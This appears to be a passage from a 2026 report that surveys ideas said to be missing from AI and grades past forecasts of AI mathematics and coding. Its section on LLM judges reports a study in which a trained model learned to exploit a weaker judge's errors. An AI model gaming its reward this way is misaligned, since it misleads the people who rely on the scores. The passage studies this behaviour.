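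## Ideas said to be still missing

Many researchers have named breakthroughs they think AI still needs, but most mean that it needs them for general intelligence, the ability to learn whatever people can learn. A system could lack some of that ability and still outperform everyone at problems whose answers can be checked, as chess programs do at chess.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That view is compatible with expecting AI to become superhuman at defined problems such as proving theorems.

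Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start his own company, made a similar claim in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). A few days later he added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing. Kaplan's statement that better methods account for most recent progress fits a return to research, but it doesn't show that the research produced or needed one large new idea.

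### Rewards for work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a checker that is practical to run on millions of attempts. In April 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asked in which areas beyond mathematics and coding developers could grade hard problems automatically. She also asked how far training in those areas would improve performance elsewhere.

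Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer that is hard to check. A chemical reaction either produces a certain substance or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet strict rules has no single right answer, yet a program may be able to check the rules instantly. Some defined problems are therefore poorly suited to this kind of training, because checking answers is too slow or expensive.

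Developers can use a language model as the judge instead. This can work because recognising good work is often easier than producing it, but training also rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 attempts, the judge would accept 100 correct answers and about 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewards would go to wrong answers. If the model solved the problem half the time, the same judge would give only 1% of its rewards to wrong answers. Judges therefore need to be most accurate on the hardest problems.

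*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether LLM judges improve if they reason before giving a verdict. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold standard" judge. Smaller judges trained on its preferences between answers then supplied the rewards for training other models. The gold-standard judge evaluated those models.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was rated highly by the gold-standard judge after training with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned. It was rated poorly after training with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, because it learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Reasoning thus made up for the first judge's smaller size. But the gold-standard judge was also a language model, so a high score from it does not show that people would prefer the answers. The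 Llama model could have learned to exploit weaknesses that the gold-standard judge shared with the reasoning judge.

The evidence on Toner's second question is less clear. A review of 2025 on the website gleech concluded that, after two years of trying, it was still unclear how much training on tasks with a checker helps with tasks that have none. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025) was pessimistic about very long tasks. Training attempts at mathematics or code then took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the harder tasks people had in mind would take 1 million to 100 million. With only one reward at the end, it is difficult to tell which of those tokens contributed to the result.

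OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents later wrote an average of 13 million tokens each and produced a correct proof. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model on attempts of that length, so the model may have learned skills from shorter attempts and combined them, as Interconnects suggested earlier research agents did.

In 2025, Toner guessed that automatic grading would spread to only a small proportion of useful tasks, but that models would then need relatively little extra training to do well at many others. That remains unsettled. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, lists the gap between "clean" and "messy" work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general intelligence. It describes attempts to measure the gap by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and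 government paperwork.

Running a café is a defined problem only if someone specifies what counts as success. Toner thought reinforcement learning could take models far beyond human performance on problems that computers can grade, and the mathematical results of 2026 support that.

### Chollet's argument about unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence means handling new tasks efficiently, not being skilled at familiar ones. In 2019 he introduced a set of puzzles called ARC to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

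The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises his 2025 argument. Language models had grown enormously, yet GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of the original puzzles, while people solved more than 95%. Chollet proposed combining a neural network, which would recognise patterns and suggest promising ideas, with a search that would assemble those ideas into a program for the new problem. The network's suggestions would keep the search small enough to be practical, much as AlphaGo's policy network did in Go.

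Chollet (2025) also wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". His organisation, ARC Prize (2025), said in December that general intelligence still needed new ideas.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harder test made of small games, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games are still defined problems, because the software detects when a player has completed a level.

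The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number a person needed on first seeing the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People can solve all the games. These are the scores of leading models on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
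|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

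ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but formed a false idea of how the whole game worked.

Some of the low scores came from the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was surprised GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but with these changes Sol completed all six levels.

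Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a system called Schema. It has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. On the published games, this raised Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model. The team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, and it could study the published games while building Schema, but these advantages are unlikely to explain most of the gain. The model could already do much of the reasoning the games required, and mainly lacked a good procedure for it.

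A new model, GPT-6 Astra, then made most of that procedure unnecessary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to complete the games.

Astra was not superhuman by this measure. The baseline for each level was the median among people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public not selected by ARC Prize for puzzle skill, so the best human player might still beat Astra. People were also much cheaper, at about $13 per attempt at a game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for almost 1,500 such attempts.

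In ARC Prize's 2026 grid-puzzle contest, which limits entrants' hardware, the winning score rose from 24% to 91%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. The entry uses an open language model compressed to run on four graphics processors. Several agents write and test programs, then another agent revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. Much of the improvement may also have come from the open model, whose training Frieder did not study.

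These results partly support Chollet's proposal, since many of the successful systems search for a program that explains their input. But the language model writes and revises the program, so the search did not require a fundamentally different kind of machine. ARC Prize now considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call it general intelligence. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

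According to Faisal, the organisers also say that leading AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them, and cite the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. They plan to use their next test, in early 2027, to look for an "invention gap" in tasks that require new ideas. This is a large change from 2025, when ARC Prize's puzzles showed that models struggled to adapt to small, unfamiliar problems with clear answers. AI may need a further breakthrough for open-ended invention, but these games no longer provide evidence that it needs one for unfamiliar defined problems.

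### Learning after release

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models stop learning when their developers release them. A user can give a model new information, but its weights, the numbers in its network, stay the same. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (September 2025), Dwarkesh said that, in Sutton's view, no amount of scaling would fix this without a new architecture.

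Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says the gap is in the algorithms. Simply training a large model on one new example can damage what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton's proposed cure starts with the size of each change. In its simplest form, training changes each weight w by

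w ← w − α × g,

where g is the direction and strength of the change suggested by the latest example and α is the step size. Developers often use the same α for the whole network. Sutton would give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those too. A weight that supports a great deal of old knowledge could then change slowly, while one with little to lose could change quickly.

NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* sets out the larger plan, in which an agent creates features that describe its surroundings, sets itself small tasks based on them, learns how to do each task, learns to predict the results, and plans with those predictions. All of these parts keep learning. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". Interconnects, however, wrote in 2025 that continual learning in large language models would take an unexpected scientific breakthrough.

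Sutton thinks this learning is necessary because the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, so an agent can't learn in advance everything it will need. He exempts games and mathematics from part of the argument. AlphaGo could plan because its programmers knew the rules of Go, and Lean shows exactly how each step changes the state of a proof. His criticism is therefore compatible with superhuman performance in games and mathematics.

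Sutton also calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because a simulated world will differ from the real one. This objection is weak in formal mathematics, where AlphaProof could learn even from mistranslated statements because Lean could still check the proofs.

Some systems already learn while working on a defined problem. AlphaProof adjusted its weights by training on variants of the theorem it was trying to prove. Frieder's agents keep their weights fixed during a game but record confirmed rules, failed guesses and useful programs in files they can read later. Javed accepts that the coding tool Cursor does a form of continual learning, because its developers update a model using data from many users at once. He wants each user to be able to teach a separate copy, which is harder because one person provides far less data.

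Notes and occasional retraining were evidently enough for the proofs of 2026, but nobody has tested whether they would be enough for a problem that takes years of new experience to solve.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel observes that companies pay for practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet (Dwarkesh, 2025). Models currently lack continual learning, the ability to learn on the job as people do. Patel argues that if they will soon gain it, this training is pointless, and if they won't, general intelligence is not close. But for a company that wants a superhuman mathematician, training on many checkable problems is worthwhile whether or not the system can also learn to run an office.

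### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own company, argues that a machine cannot gain a good understanding of the physical world by predicting text. He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it.

Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of each leaf. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), first turns each part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. If E is the network that makes the summaries and P is the network that predicts them, training aims to reduce

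the distance between P(E(x)) and E(y),

where x is the part of the video the system sees and y is the part it must predict. Training also has to stop E from giving every video the same summary, which would make the prediction perfect and useless.

In 2025 Meta trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of trials. This was a step towards a useful world model, but a person would hardly ever fail at the task.

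LeCun has also argued that if a language model might make a fatal error at any token, longer answers are less likely to be correct, and very long ones almost never are. This would apply to mathematics too. The calculation is the same as the one for long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and it assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models do recover, by testing an idea and trying another if the test fails. The long proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that accumulating errors do not keep these models from solving defined problems.

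Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, stands between LeCun and those who expect scaling to be enough. In late 2025 he wanted companies to push scaling as far as possible, but suspected that general intelligence would also take one or two more breakthroughs, and he named world models and continual learning among the missing abilities. His company's own models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so he was plainly not claiming that AI needed these breakthroughs for every hard problem.

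Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he knew of no real case in which a system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he said there might be a counterexample. Google DeepMind's MuZero is one. In 2019 it learned to predict the parts of a game that mattered for planning, without being given the rules, and then used those predictions to search ahead. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend. But Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 casts doubt on even this claim, because the model named the parts of unfamiliar games, inferred how they interacted and planned several moves ahead.

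But those games are small and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Javed's example of a harder task is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. This could be a defined problem, since anyone can check whether the drone completes a course without hitting anything. But checking would be slow, each failure could destroy a drone, and a simulation might get the echoes or motor wear wrong. Superhuman performance on some defined problems could therefore require a breakthrough in learning about the physical world, even though mathematics didn't need one.

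### Explicit symbols and rules

Gary Marcus, who questioned OpenAI's account of its Erdős result, has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In one of his early examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers from a training set in which every number ended in 0. A person would infer the rule "copy the number" and apply it to a number ending in 1, but the network usually produced a 0 at the end. It had learned about the digits it had seen but had not learned a rule that applies to every value of a variable.

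Marcus therefore favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with components such as logic, databases or computer programs. AlphaGo was already neurosymbolic in a broad sense, because an ordinary tree search directed its neural networks. In July 2025 Marcus argued that language models' gains from running Python code had vindicated the approach. By that standard, a reasoning model that uses Lean and writes programs already has the symbolic components he wanted, so the idea is no longer missing.

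Tools matter a lot for some defined problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, but models have also solved hard problems without tools, as OpenAI said its 2025 Olympiad system did.

ARC Prize found that Astra, when playing unfamiliar games without being able to run code, invented a compact notation for its notes. The notation recorded the positions of objects, the actions of controls and plans such as extending one part of a mechanism and then retracting another. The symbols were explicit and people could read them, but a neural network wrote and interpreted them, so nothing guaranteed that it would apply its own rules correctly. When ARC Prize separately let Astra run programs, the model wrote software for each game, including a maze solver and a tool that compared its predictions with what happened.

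Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how well symbolic methods perform on their own. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a grid puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of about $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That was higher than either system's score alone, though the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

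Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and their result supports that position. Symbolic search was extremely cheap to run and added something the neural system lacked, but the leading entries of 2026 did far better with language models that wrote the programs themselves.

Marcus could still be right that a general intelligence needs reliable rules built into it. Claude Fable 5.2 proposes an illegal chess move in almost 2% of positions, although it can surely state the rules. For a defined problem, developers can often fix this with a separate program that rejects illegal moves.

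## Forecasts of superhuman performance and how they have fared

If AI still lacks an important idea, superhuman performance should arrive later than recent trends suggest. Forecasts that gave dates let us compare such expectations with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems much later than it did, but several well-known predictions that AI would do people's jobs by a certain date did not come true in time.

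### How to score a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 10% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50%, which is no better than a coin flip, scores 0.25 either way.

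The 10% forecast could still have been the right one to make. If the event really had a 10% chance, the forecast's expected squared error would be 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Its expected error would be lower than the 50% forecast's as long as the real chance was below 30%.

One event can't show what the real chance was. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they rate at 10% happen about a tenth of the time, and we need many forecasts to check that. Among ten independent events with a 10% chance each, three or more will happen about 7% of the time. A single surprise is still some evidence that the forecast was too low, because an event with a 50% chance is five times as likely to happen as one with a 10% chance.

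EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but those in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

Forecasts about AI and mathematics are also far from independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, their forecasts for the Olympiad, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis will all be too low. Several such misses may come from one mistaken belief, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of unrelated misses.

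### The Olympiad and the survey of AI researchers

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks, including subject experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the forecasts had squared errors of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

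AI researchers also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in harder mathematics. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. Respondents expected AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals in 22 years, or about 2045, and of solving long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize Problem in 27 years, or about 2050.

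By May 2026, Timothy Gowers was willing to recommend an AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. The survey's wording leaves some doubt about whether the first milestone has been met, since proving one such theorem is easier than proving them regularly. Both events came within three years of the survey, whereas the researchers' median forecasts had put the milestones about two decades away.

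### A bet about the *Annals*

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce number theory papers by itself at the level of those published in the *Annals* in 2025. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won. Those terms favour Litt only if AI's chance of succeeding is below 25%, so he probably thought the chance was lower than that and Besiroglu probably thought it was higher.

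Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, after OpenAI's ten results. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he explained that AI had not yet met the exact terms but that he expected it to very soon. He had thought that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models were doing high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics. They still lacked many skills that people use, though their superhuman abilities elsewhere could make up for those gaps.

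### When a Millennium problem counts as solved

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The panel consists of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, 2025, *Wave 2*). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

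OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes about a year later, but the 2027 forecast may still turn out to be too high. For the forecasting question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score for his 2%, even though AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. The 2030 question could still resolve either way, because the Clay Mathematics Institute took more than seven years after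 the proof of the Poincaré conjecture was published to award the prize.

Mayland gave most weight to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was nearly right about the date, but it was OpenAI that found the proof, about 20 months after he spoke. In June 2025, the Clay institute's president had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

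### Ten per cent for another Millennium problem in 2026

After the Navier–Stokes proof, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about the remaining Millennium problems in wave 13 of LEAP. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on November 20, so on that wording the forecast's Brier score is 0.81.

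These superforecasters already expected solutions to come much faster than they had in the past. Their 10% chance, with less than four months of the year left, corresponds to at least one solution about every three years. Before September, mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 26 years since the institute chose them. The superforecasters would have needed to expect an even greater change to do well on this question.

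### Metaculus, Manifold and Tao on the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved in December 2059, according to Metaculus' *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the median on a separate Metaculus question about the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't update their predictions, so the people paying attention probably expected a somewhat earlier date.

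Terence Tao was less optimistic than the final Metaculus median. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that, about a month before the proof, Tao suggested 2050. Williams describes this as speculation about when an AI-assisted proof might come. Tao gave no probability, so we can't give him a Brier score. Someone whose best guess is 2050 might still give the next year a few per cent.

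A median date has the same limitation. If the chance of a proof had been the same every year, a median of 2035 would imply about 8% a year, or 0.9% in any 40 days. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave only a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognised that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that someone might already have a proof.

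Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, also gave low odds to a proof. In October 2025, in the market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, they gave 86% to no proof, 8% to a collaboration between people and AI, 3% to AI alone and 3% to people alone. The eventual proof was a collaboration, but the market also requires publication in a prestigious journal, so it could still end with "no proof" if publication takes too long.

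In April 2026, traders in a narrower Manifold market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, put the odds at 3%. Anthropic's mathematician found the proof, so the forecast did very well even though a surprising event had occurred.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025, superforecasters in 2022 | 2.3% | yes | 0.95 |
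| Olympiad gold by 2025, subject experts in 2022 | 8.6% | yes | 0.84 |
| Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026, superforecasters | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| Riemann hypothesis proved within 40 days, Claude | 0.05% | yes | 0.999 |
| OpenAI first to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027, Manifold traders | 3% | no | 0.0009 |

The superforecasters' 2.3% and Claude's 0.05% receive nearly the same Brier score, although one probability is 46 times the other. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, is −ln p when an event happens, where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. That is 3.8 for the first forecast and 7.6 for the second, so the logarithmic score penalizes mistaken near-certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does.

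### How much the markets can tell us

Many of the markets on these questions were too small to be reliable. Manifold had two almost identical markets on the year in which AI would solve a Millennium problem, each with only about 50 traders. Traders gave the years 2025 to 2029 a 31% chance in one market and 55% in the other, though these figures may come from different days.

In April 2026, traders in Manifold's market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 68% chance of a solution before 2032 but a 66% chance of one before 2033. These probabilities are inconsistent, because any solution before 2032 also comes before 2033. Nobody had made the few trades that could correct them.

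A small group's forecast can also move in the wrong direction. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), forecasters predicted when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median of 14 forecasters was December 2033, and they gave a 39% chance of it happening before 2030. After three more people joined, the median was December 2035 and the estimated chance before 2030 was 26.5%. One or two sceptical newcomers could have caused this shift, so it doesn't show that informed people had become more pessimistic.

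### Forecasts that were too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions. By September 2026, it had settled five of eleven and judged only one correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. It counted these four as wrong:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks).
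- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI).

The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Most of these predictions also lack a precise test. "Join the workforce" could mean a few trial projects or millions of agents, so another judge might grade that prediction differently. The prediction about radiologists is easier to grade, because they still had jobs in 2021.

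The best-known detailed forecast also predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress through the end of 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though most of its descriptions of events were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%.

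At 65% of the predicted pace, the progress expected in the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months, and the progress expected in the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take about 51. The events the scenario predicted for 2027 would then happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. This was a moderate error, since many forecasters missed the date of the Riemann proof by decades, and the scenario made far more claims that could prove wrong.

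### Why forecasts of mathematics were so late

The mathematical forecasts predicted success too late, partly because people assumed a machine would need many other abilities before it could solve a famous problem. In 2024, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that he wouldn't want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. This view implies that only an AI better than people at almost everything could produce the proof. The best answer to it is Litt's explanation of his lost bet, that models could solve hard problems without acquiring all the skills a mathematician uses.

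Forecasters also relied on the rate at which people had solved these problems. LEAP's more sceptical respondents pointed out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. Mayland looked further back and estimated that the problems were about 100 years old on average. The past rate is a reasonable starting point for human mathematicians, because their numbers change slowly, but it works poorly when a company can put 10,000 agents on a problem for a few days.

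People outside the companies could not see the strongest models. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes only eight days after the company began training the model they ran on. Forecasters had to guess how good unannounced models would be and which problems companies would spend money on.

Some of LEAP's respondents also thought that the existing kind of language model could never do this work. They called for "entirely new architectures" or doubted that pattern matching could lead to deep creativity. Most of those who gave higher odds expected small improvements to language models to be enough, especially when combined with Lean and human collaborators. This second group turned out to be closer on timing. It is less clear whether they were right about methods, since the companies keep their training secret.

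In March 2026, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a different kind of breakthrough, either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas of it. If the chain of theta lifts in Alpöge and Claude's proof is such a connection, he correctly predicted what the problem required but misjudged how long AI would take to find it.

Another possibility is that the problem was easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, as accepting this point but suggesting that much more efficient AI methods might then also be easier to find than expected. That is a fair reason not to take comfort from the explanation, though one surprise in number theory is weak evidence about AI research. The explanation also doesn't excuse the forecasts, since estimating the difficulty was part of the task.

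### Epoch AI's forecast for theorem proving

In early 2025, an essay published by Epoch AI gave a "3 in 5 chance" that by the end of 2027 AI would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. In its unusually clear test, the AI has 30 days to correctly prove or disprove a mathematical statement. It must succeed more often, on average, than any individual mathematician could in the same time.

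The essay extrapolated from existing methods. Reinforcement learning had taken AI past human level in Go, and language models supplied the broad knowledge that mathematics also needs. DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, so companies could afford to do much more of it. The essay also predicted that groups of AI systems working together would be another way to use more computation, as they later were in work on Navier–Stokes.

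The forecast has a year left, but AI may already have passed the test. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Human mathematicians would also struggle with arbitrary statements, because most statements would fall outside their field. But nobody has yet run a fair trial of AI against mathematicians, so the forecast is not settled.

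Epoch AI's essay did predict that AI would need new breakthroughs in long-term memory, autonomy, robotics, and handling images and other kinds of data to reach the broader goal of doing all economically valuable work. It also described reasoning models as unlikely to automate all of AI research within a few years, because much of that research depends on slow experiments.

### Superhuman coders and AI researchers

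The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research much sooner. It has used three milestones that are easy to confuse:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (*AI 2027*) | AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
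| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |

*AI 2027* placed the arrival of its superhuman coder in March 2027. Forecasters at FutureSearch (2025), who helped write the timeline forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

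The scenario assumes new breakthroughs, with AI agents helping a fictional company find a way for models to keep richer memories than written notes allow and a better way to learn from solutions that take a lot of computation to produce. The project's later forecasts for coding instead extend measured trends.

One trend is the time horizon that METR measures, the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate. METR defines the length by how long a skilled person needs. With steady growth, the wait for a milestone is

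doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

Suppose a model can reliably do one-hour tasks and an Automated Coder needs to do tasks of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. Task length would have to double 12.6 times. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes 69 months. If one working year is enough and the doubling time is four months, it takes 44 months.

Daniel Kokotajlo made these two changes in early 2026 because new models had improved quickly and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Along with other new data, they moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The actual model is more complicated and can let the trend speed up, but the example shows how strongly the date depends on a requirement that nobody has measured.

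The forecasters recognised this weakness. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. With successive doublings, an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. They have also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

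Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rely on METR's study of Anthropic for their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR guessed that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and the forecasters calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, all of the post's forecasters thought one would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

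That is a large change to base mainly on one uncertain estimate. The forecast also assumes that progress in coding and short experiments will carry over to choosing research directions. But it does not depend on people having a new idea, since the AI systems would make later improvements themselves. If the forecasters are right, the breakthroughs that other researchers list as missing might also arrive sooner.

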